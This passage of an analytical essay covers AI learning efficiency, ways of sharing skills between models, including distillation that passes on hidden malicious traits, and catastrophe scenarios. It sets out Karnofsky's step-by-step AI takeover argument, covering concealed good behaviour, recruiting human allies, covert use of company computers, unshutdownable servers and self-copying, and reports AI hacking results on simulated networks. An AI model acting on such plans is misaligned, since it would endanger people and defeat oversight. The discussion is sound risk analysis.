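where *l* is the number of the level, *h<sub>l</sub>* is the number of actions a typical person needed on that level, and *a<sub>l</sub>* is the number the AI needed. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Trying things at random therefore earns almost nothing, even if it eventually works.

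When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is with the 7.8% that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the same harness.

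The models struggled earlier partly because they could remember so little. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In July, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations to fit in its working memory. This tripled the model's scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

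Astra improved in the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% on a second harness that used these memory features, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". A model can therefore seem unable to learn when it is failing to keep what it has already worked out. This weakens the objection that models learn poorly on the job, although a game is much shorter and simpler than a job.

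Astra also learned from less experience than most people. With the memory features, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, so an expert player might do better.

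Astra wrote detailed notes about objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it invented for each game. In a separate test that let it run its own code, it wrote small programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find a route, another to handle fights and a third to predict the guards' movements. Chollet's formal theory describes learning as producing a "skill program" for each task, which Astra literally did in this test.

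Yet Astra's 99.9% result cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if that covered each of the test's 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so on that assumption Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person who completed the game. Astra did need fewer examples than a person, while AlphaZero needed far more but learned in much less calendar time.

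### Is learning itself becoming more efficient?

Astra's result is evidence against the assumption that general intelligence stays fixed while an AI's other advantages grow. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats how efficiently an AI uses actions as a measure of how efficiently it learns. By that measure, AI went from far below the human level to above it in six months. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who also saw a meaningful change in how efficiently the model learns.

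But the number of actions measures only the experience a player gets during the game. Chollet's formula also counts what the player knew beforehand. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the model could have started with much of the solution, and its apparent efficiency would partly come from that earlier training. Keeping the test games secret stops a developer from training on those exact games, but not from creating similar ones to train on. Chollet argued in 2019 that such a test should not be used to compare people with AI systems that have more prior knowledge.

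The games also cover only a narrow range of situations. ARC Prize notes that their rules never change at random and that each game has a definite goal, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what was worth trying, and giving them much more time did not help them decide.

It may not matter to an employer whether Astra learns efficiently or started with unusually useful knowledge, since the next skill is cheaper to acquire either way. The distinction does matter for the weaker claim. If a model needed half as many examples as a person in most unfamiliar fields, and prior training could not explain the difference, it would have superior general intelligence by Chollet's definition. Some of its advantage over people would then come from the ability that the weaker claim holds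 fixed.

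## Spreading a skill and combining several

A developer that has trained one model in a skill can give the skill to any number of identical models by copying the weights. Adding it to a model that has already learned something else is harder. Small add-on files can add the skill to models that started from the same weights, and training on the skilled model's answers can add it to almost any model. But merging several separately learned skills into one set of weights usually produces a worse model than training one model on them together.

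### Copying the whole model

A full copy has the skill exactly as the original does and needs no further training. It also has any faults the original picked up, and the model it replaces loses whatever it had learned on its own.

An operator could avoid that loss by keeping a separate full version of the model for every skill. But ten versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for 17 H100 chips to hold. Requests for different versions also can't share a batch, because the chips must fetch different weights for each version, so the operator loses much of the saving from batching that makes ordinary service cheap.

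### Small add-on weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, stores a skill in a much smaller file. The training program leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them, which engineers call an adapter. For a table of weights *W*, the corrected table is

*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables, *r* (the rank) is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* is a fixed scaling number. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain about 262,000, or 1/256 as many. In exchange, the correction can alter *W* in only 16 independent directions.

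Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports experiments with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. With small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did, if the adapters covered every layer. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store and, in some tests, when batches were large. Each training pass took about two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because the program didn't have to compute a gradient for every original weight.

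In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines explains this by counting bits of information. The grade for each attempt at a mathematics problem provides about one bit at most, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide no more than 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama has about 3 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it can store nearly 20 times as much information as the training can provide.

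That adapter would be a file of about 6 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. A skill that took hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn could therefore cross a gigabit home connection in a twentieth of a second. Text contains more information, roughly one bit per token, so the same adapter would be full after about 6 million tokens, or some 50 books. Memorising the text word for word would take that much capacity, but learning only the useful parts should take less.

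A server can keep many adapters in memory beside one copy of the original weights, and apply different adapters to different requests in the same batch. A thousand rank-16 adapters for this Llama model would take just under 100 gigabytes, compared with 16 terabytes for a thousand full versions. However, an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so each new base model needs new adapters.

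### Training on another model's answers

Distillation can pass a skill between models with different weights and designs. A teacher model produces answers, and a student model is trained to imitate them. In its simplest form, distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

The student can learn more from each token if it also has access to the teacher's probabilities. If *p<sub>S</sub>*(*v*) and *p<sub>T</sub>*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a possible next token *v*, the training program can reduce the sum over all tokens of

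*p<sub>S</sub>*(*v*) × log(*p<sub>S</sub>*(*v*)/*p<sub>T</sub>*(*v*))

which is zero when the two models agree. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every step. The student then gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, and gets them token by token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one grade for a whole attempt.

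Distillation can be very cheap. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. After training, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, up from 8. The $14 excludes the work of choosing the questions and any failed experiments. The Qwen model already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, and the examples may mainly have taught it to reason at greater length.

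Copying a wider range of abilities costs more. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fudan University (2026). The blogger zeetwii estimated in *So you want to steal a model?* that those exchanges cost at most $3.2 million, assuming 8,000 tokens each at $25 per million. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, with about a tenth of that going to the final training of released models. A competitor that learns what works can avoid much of the rest.

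The comparison understates the cost of distillation, because $3.2 million buys only the answers. The laboratories still had to build and train their own models, and the answers would not have contained everything Claude could do. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact as very mixed and notes that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

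Most distillation is less contentious. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, as Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains. They can also distil from models whose weights are public. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on text from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

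A student learns only from the situations its training covers. If nobody asks the teacher about rare tax cases, the student may handle common ones well and fail on the rare ones. A small student may also lack the capacity to do what its teacher does.

### Traits that spread along with the skill

Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, and used the rest to fine-tune a student that had started from the same weights as the teacher. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

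In another test, the teacher had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of questions, while students trained on an ordinary model's numbers almost never did.

A little algebra shows why sharing the original weights matters. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change *Δ*, and that *J* is a table showing how strongly each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*JΔ*, where *η* sets the size of the step and *J*<sup>T</sup> is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and *Δ*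 is

*Δ* · *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*JΔ* = *η*|*JΔ*|<sup>2</sup>

which is never negative. Unless the outputs already match, imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire the love of owls, because the step might change other weights. If the two models started from unrelated weights, *Δ* would not be small and the argument would not apply.

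Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training. Without the prompt, the figure was 13%, compared with 9% before training.

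Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect with full fine-tuning, in a model with only 160 million weights. They also found a much weaker effect between unrelated models. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any student in the comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. This fell to 14% of students, typically by 2.5 points, when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), an OLMo teacher failed to pass any of three animal preferences to a Qwen student.

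Reading the data is a poor defence against hidden traits. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared, and in Pythia models between 40% and 92% of the effect remained. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can find and block a hidden trait even when nobody knows in advance what the trait is. It has worked on one model so far, and it relies on the trait showing up in every kind of task, so it might miss one that appears only in special circumstances.

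Copies of one model are the most exposed to this problem, because they share their original weights. If one copy develops a fault while learning a useful skill, and the others train on its work, they may acquire both. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to spread in clusters, so the fault the other copies acquire may differ from the first copy's.

### Adding skills together

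Suppose that two copies of a model have learned different skills, and a developer wants both skills in one model. Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed simply adding the changes. If *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the list of original weights and *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the list after fine-tuning on skill *i*, the merged model has the weights

*θ*<sub>0</sub> + *λ*[(*θ*<sub>1</sub> − *θ*<sub>0</sub>) + (*θ*<sub>2</sub> − *θ*<sub>0</sub>) + … + (*θ<sub>n</sub>* − *θ*<sub>0</sub>)]

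where *λ* is a number that the developer adjusts by trial and error. This requires almost no computing and none of the original training data. It can also work in reverse. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write toxic text and then subtracted the change from the original weights, which reduced the toxic share of its output from 4.8% to 0.8%.

The changes interfere when they move the same weight in opposite directions. If one skill raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.4 and another lowers it from 1.0 to 0.6, adding the two changes puts it back at 1.0, and both skills get worse. Yadav and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem with a method called TIES-Merging. It discards the smallest changes, works out whether the increases or the decreases to each weight are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction.

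They tested merging on two vision models, combining eight image-recognition tasks in each. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| How the skills were combined | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate specialists | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all eight tasks | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| TIES-Merging | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| Plain averaging of the weights | 65.8 | 79.6 |

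Training one model on all eight skills reduced accuracy very little, so the network had room for them all. Merging reduced it much more, because each specialist had learned without adjusting to the others. TIES-Merging trailed joint training by 15.3 points in the smaller model and 7.5 in the larger one. Today's language models are far larger still, but merging skills such as negotiation and accounting may be harder than merging eight kinds of image recognition.

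Teaching one model the skills in sequence avoids merging, but the model may forget what it learned earlier. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using up to about 20 billion tokens. At the usual low ranks, models trained with LoRA learned the new subject less well but kept more of their other abilities. This is consistent with the Thinking Machines result, since 20 billion tokens contain far more than a small adapter can store.

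An operator can also remove an adapter and get the original model back exactly, so none of its abilities are permanently lost. But with separate adapters, a person or program has to choose the right one for each request, and interference becomes a problem again when a task needs two skills at once.

### Instructions and tools

A model can also acquire a skill by reading about it. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes programs. The model starts with only the name and a short description of each skill, and opens the full instructions when a task needs them. If each description took 50 tokens, a thousand skills would take up 50,000 tokens of working memory. A 5,000-token manual would add to that only while the model was using it.

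Instructions work with any model that can follow them, people can read and correct them, and adding them doesn't change the model's weights. But their usefulness depends on the model's ability. A model can learn from a manual which form to file, but nobody becomes a chess grandmaster just by reading a book. Instructions from an untrustworthy source can also tell the model to do something harmful.

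A tool can supply an ability that a model lacks. A language model that sends each position to the chess program Stockfish plays superhuman chess without learning to play well itself. Every copy of the model can use the same program, and a better version of the program improves them all at once. A tool helps only with problems that the model can put into a form the tool accepts.

### How much of Sotala's prediction exists

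In the most extreme version of the skill-sharing that Sotala imagined in 2012, a whole population of digital minds would rely on a few shared modules for nearly all its skills, and each member would learn very little for itself.

The table compares today's methods. Its sizes are for the 8-billion-weight Llama, assuming 1,000 distillation examples of 5,000 tokens each and instructions of 5,000 tokens.

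| Method | What moves | Approximate size | Can the receiver have a different base? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Everything | 16 GB | Yes, but the copy replaces it | The receiver loses its own skills |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1 | A small correction | 6 MB | No | Limited capacity |
| Task arithmetic | A change to every weight | 16 GB | No | Interference |
| Distillation | Examples of behaviour | 20 MB | Yes | Needs training, and can spread other traits |
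| Written instructions | Text | 20 KB | Yes | Depends on the reader's ability |

Adapters are the closest thing to Sotala's modules. Once one copy has learned a skill as an adapter, every copy with the same base model can use it within seconds. Developers make adapters by ordinary training, without working out what the adapter's weights mean, whereas Sotala expected that sharing skills would depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. His extreme case exists in a limited form when thousands of copies depend on the same chess engine or search tool.

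Nobody has yet made modules that fit any model and can be combined freely without losing performance. This may not matter much for well-defined work, because the operator can load one adapter at a time. It matters more for jobs like running a company, where a single decision may involve law, finance and an employee's feelings.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that specialised systems could together do everything people expect of a general AI. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a particular kind of task and then stops. A translation service, for example, might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use it only to turn one text into another. It would not need long-term goals of its own.

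Drexler points out that human organisations already work this way. A company's chemists, accountants and engineers can train at the same time because little in one field depends on the others, and whoever coordinates them needs to know only a small part of what each knows.

He also described how a system might match tasks to services. It would represent each task and each service as a vector, so that similar ones pointed in similar directions. A standard measure of similarity between vectors *u* and *v* is

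(*u* · *v*)/(|*u*||*v*|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and usually close to 0 when they are unrelated. Existing software could already find the closest matches among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds. If no service was close enough, the system would pass the task to a service that trains new services, and if that failed, to a broader one that does AI research. Each fallback would cover more tasks but would be slower and more expensive.

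The whole system can cover tasks that nobody planned for because one of its services makes new services. In slides for a workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". He therefore claimed only that no single agent would need general intelligence, not that the system would lack it.

Drexler's full proposal goes well beyond the weaker claim. He expected many services to become superhuman and AI technology to improve itself at an accelerating rate through automated AI research. That would be an intelligence explosion, though without an individual AI that rewrites itself. Only his idea that many narrow skills add up to broad ability applies to the weaker claim.

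### Choosing the right skill

The case against Drexler's picture is that choosing, combining and checking skills itself takes general intelligence. Suppose a factory's output suddenly falls. The cause might be a worn bearing, poor materials, an accounting error or a dispute among the staff. There may be an excellent service for each problem, but the description "output has fallen" fits all of them about equally well, so the system has to form a theory of what is wrong before it can tell which service it needs.

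Choosing services is harder when they must be combined. With 1,000 services, there are 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose five in sequence, allowing repeats. Errors also accumulate. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, the sequence works only about 60% of the time. A coordinator that noticed and repaired nine out of ten failures would raise this to about 95%. But it would have to recognise bad results in fields where it is not the expert.

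Drexler would reply that coordination is another service. Much of it is routine, and a simple program can send a French contract to the translation service. But an unfamiliar problem like the factory's requires a system that can learn about situations nobody trained it for, and such a system isn't narrow even if we call it a service.

The critics are therefore right that some part of the system needs general intelligence, but that part needs no more than a capable person has. A hospital director, for example, can manage surgeons without being able to operate. The weaker claim is that specialised skills would make a reasoner of ordinary general ability superhuman. This already assumes the general intelligence that the critics say is needed, so their argument doesn't refute it.

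Current systems are closer to this than to a collection of separate services. Drexler was right that developers would train for particular tasks and that neural networks would use conventional software as tools. He also cited a translation network that had divided its work among thousands of small "experts" without instructions to do so, and Ergo uses only a twentieth of its weights for each token. But those parts belong to a single network trained as a whole, and a customer can't use one separately.

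Developers who train separate specialist models often combine them afterwards. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used their outputs to train one broad model. DeepSeek reported that the broad model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning removed the difference. This method, called distillation, can therefore combine skills with much less loss than Yadav and colleagues found when they merged the weights of vision models, though it needs far more computing.

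The coordinator is usually a broad model too. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, the lead agent is a general-purpose language model that plans the work and assigns it to other agents. A lack of ability would also do the most harm in this role. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could already do all the engineering, but they chose poor experiments and kept to weak ideas. Another engineering skill would not have helped them choose better experiments or ideas.

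## How these advantages could lead to catastrophe

AIs that reason no better than people could cause a catastrophe by greatly outnumbering them or by being very good at one dangerous skill. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that a large population of such AIs could defeat all of humanity, and Kaj Sotala argued in 2018 that a single decisive skill might be enough. Tests of hacking ability now support part of Sotala's argument, though they used simulated networks with no human defenders.

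### Karnofsky's argument

By "defeat", Karnofsky means that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Training the AI costs far more than running it, so its developer can run a very large number of copies.
3. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware and more copies. They also find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.
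4. The AIs coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity.
5. They obtain property and servers that people can't shut down.
6. From there, they build enough military power, or take over enough of other people's computers and equipment, to win.

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AIs want to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and leaves the reason to later posts. He also says little about how the AIs would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could email one another. His argument is therefore conditional. The risk is the chance that a large population of AIs comes to share a hostile aim, multiplied by the chance that it would then succeed. Karnofsky argues only that the second chance is high enough to worry about. He starts there because very few things could end civilisation even if they tried, so he thinks people should be nervous about building something that could.

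The population's growth rate depends on how much each copy earns beyond its running cost. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, a copy that writes 10 tokens per second costs about $16,000 a year. If each copy earned $32,000 a year, it could pay for itself and one more, so the population would double every year. Growing from 140,000 copies, the rough estimate for Llama 3, to Karnofsky's 300 million would take about 11 years. If each copy earned $160,000 a year, the population could grow tenfold every year and reach 300 million in a little over three years.

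This arithmetic leaves out some obstacles. At today's price, 300 million copies would cost nearly $5 trillion a year. Their wages would fall as they competed for work, and somebody would have to make the chips. The copies would also have to control their earnings, which would normally belong to the company running them. But the company might spend the money on more copies itself. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous, because it is profitable.

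He describes how the AIs might then escape human control. They would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, since an isolated revolt would fail. Some would use payments, threats or promises to recruit human allies, who could legally own the buildings and servers the AIs used. Others might appear to work for a company while using its computers for their own purposes. A protected site could eventually become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

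Karnofsky thinks running only a few AIs could be dangerous too, because a lot of computing hardware that could run human-level AI would not be running it. A single escaped AI could rent or steal some of this hardware and make copies of itself, with little competition from other AIs.

To show why numbers and ordinary skills might be enough, he imagines a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most readers would find that alarming, but the comparison supports his conclusion only if people confined to online work can gain physical power through it, which is disputed in several of the objections to his argument.

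### One dangerous skill

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala argued that AI could cause a disaster in many separate ways, any one of which would be enough. He thought writers had focused too much on a single scenario, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its developers and takes over the world.

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sotala's own summary, *Some conceptual highlights* (2018), adds the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe. He sets the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths. An AI that killed a large part of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

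An AI might gain such an advantage from what Sotala calls a crucial capability, even if it were worse than people at everything else. His examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good the AI would have to be depends on the defences it faced, so the same skill in biological warfare would be less dangerous in a world better at detecting and treating disease. Sotala also points out that causing enormous harm doesn't always take superhuman ability, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

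The AI also doesn't have to escape. Its owners might release it because they wanted to keep up with competitors, trusted it, or thought confining it was wrong. It might even be in charge while confined. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so no employee dares to go against its advice.

Rivalry between AIs could make one act even when it is likely to fail. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of succeeding if it acts now, and a 40% chance if it prepares for another year. There is also an 80% chance that a rival will act during that year and make success impossible. Waiting gives it only a 20% × 40% = 8% chance, so it does better to act now. In the scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several weak systems make this calculation, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

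Having several routes to disaster raises the total risk, but by less than if the routes were independent. If five independent routes each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. But most of Sotala's routes require an AI that acts against people's interests. If the chance of such an AI were 8%, the chance of at least one of those routes happening could not exceed 8%. One route can also lead to another. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala noted that people might gradually give an AI a great deal of power, and that it might later find a way to become far more powerful.

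### When people supply the aim

An AI need not be hostile to contribute to a catastrophe if a person who wants to cause harm uses it. Sotala lists release by criminals or terrorists as one way an AI could get free, but such people could also keep the AI under their control and use it as a tool.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that even human-level help from AI could let groups other than governments obtain biological, chemical or cyber weapons of mass destruction. It predicts that AIs superhuman only in a field such as biology or robotics will make even more destructive weapons cheap, including swarms of autonomous drones.

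A human user can also make up for the kind of poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in research agents. The user could choose the target and the overall plan, and leave only the technical work to the AI.

Developers that control access to their models can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. They lose these options when they publish a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that anyone can then remove the safeguards and run the model in private, and that nobody can recall the copies. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of two open-weight models.

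Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* also points out that measures against one danger can make another worse. For example, surveillance intended to catch terrorists can gradually extend to everyone else.

### Which advantages the scenarios need

The table compares Karnofsky's scenario with three of Sotala's and with misuse. It leaves out Sotala's classic takeover, which depends on an intelligence explosion.

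| Scenario | Speed | Large numbers | Fast sharing of information | One very strong skill | Source of the harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's takeover | Helpful | Essential | Helpful, but email might do | Not needed | The AIs |
| Gradual takeover, in which people hand over more and more decisions | Helpful | Essential | Helpful | Not needed | The AIs, once in control |
| Wars of the desperate AIs | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Essential | Several competing AIs |
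| The trusted adviser | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Essential (strategy) | The AI |
| Misuse | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Essential in most cases | A person or group |

None of these scenarios requires copies to exchange weights or activations. Exchanging them would mainly help the copies learn faster and act together without writing messages that people could read. Speed would help the AI in every scenario by leaving people less time to respond, but it would not be enough to cause a catastrophe without many copies or a dangerous skill.

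### What tests of hacking show

Cyberwarfare is the easiest of Sotala's examples to test, because researchers can simulate a network and check whether an attack succeeded. AISI built a simulated corporate network, or "range", called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

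With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference between three and six. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the later version was much stronger in general. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

A small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to a long attack. If every step has the same chance of success, an AI that succeeds at about 96.3% of steps will finish a 32-step attack 30% of the time, while raising that to 98.4% lets it finish 60% of the time. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could almost complete the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

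AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
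|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Success in every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Success in every completed run |

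Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra may be its fastest run. AISI gave the models a goal but no plan. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

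These results are evidence of skill more than of speed, because an alert security team could have time to respond within 15 hours. Copying the AI would make that skill more dangerous. If real networks were as easy to break into as Zero Energy, an attacker could break into 10,000 of them at once for about $1.7 million in model costs.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The Zero Energy simulation differed from an attack on a real network in important ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded during the attack. The software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had to switch off one of Windows's built-in protections to run the simulation. A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

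In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Weakness at evasion is a major gap for an attacker who has to avoid attention. If it has a 90% chance of going unnoticed at each of 20 steps, it will get through all of them unnoticed only 12% of the time. Evasion also seems to be improving slowly. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed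 against fully hardened targets.

The simulations may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Haigh noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

No test covers the step from breaking into networks to killing ten million people. To cause a catastrophe, rather than just steal a company's research, an attacker would have to disable services that many people need to survive and keep them disabled despite repairs, or gain control of dangerous equipment. The ranges support Sotala's claim that an AI can become very good at a crucial capability without being superintelligent, but they don't show how much damage that capability could do.

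### Bodies and factories

Karnofsky argues that AIs would not need bodies to cause a catastrophe, because they could pay or persuade people to act for them, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. People might also give them control of such equipment for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

Human helpers would create weaknesses, however. They can change their minds or talk to the police, and governments can freeze the money used to pay them. An AI that depended on a few essential people would be much less secure than one that controlled its own machines.

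New weapons and factories also take a long time to build. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from first design to large-scale production, and faster thinking would mainly shorten the design work. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI could take over existing computers, factories and laboratories instead of building its own. But that argument is about a superintelligence, which might find uses for that equipment that an AI with ordinary reasoning would miss.

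A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that AIs would gain nothing by defeating humanity if the power stations then failed and the AIs shut down. They would first need enough robots to run power stations, drive trucks, extract raw materials and build more robots. The commenter thought this would take many thousands of humanlike robots, and perhaps a million. Another commenter replied that the AIs could run on existing equipment for decades before they had to make new chips.

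If 5% of existing chips failed every year, half would be left after about 13 years and a fifth after 30. But the chips would be useless without electricity, so keeping the power stations running would be more urgent than replacing chips.

These difficulties apply mainly to a takeover in which the AIs survive. An AI that didn't care about its own survival, or a person who used one to kill, would not need an economy afterwards. The gradual takeover also avoids most of these difficulties, because people would build the robots and factories themselves before losing control of them.

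### Switching off the servers

People can switch off a data centre only if they know which one to switch off and are willing to do it. Karnofsky thinks the AIs could hide some of their activity or spread it over many sites. He also expects warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

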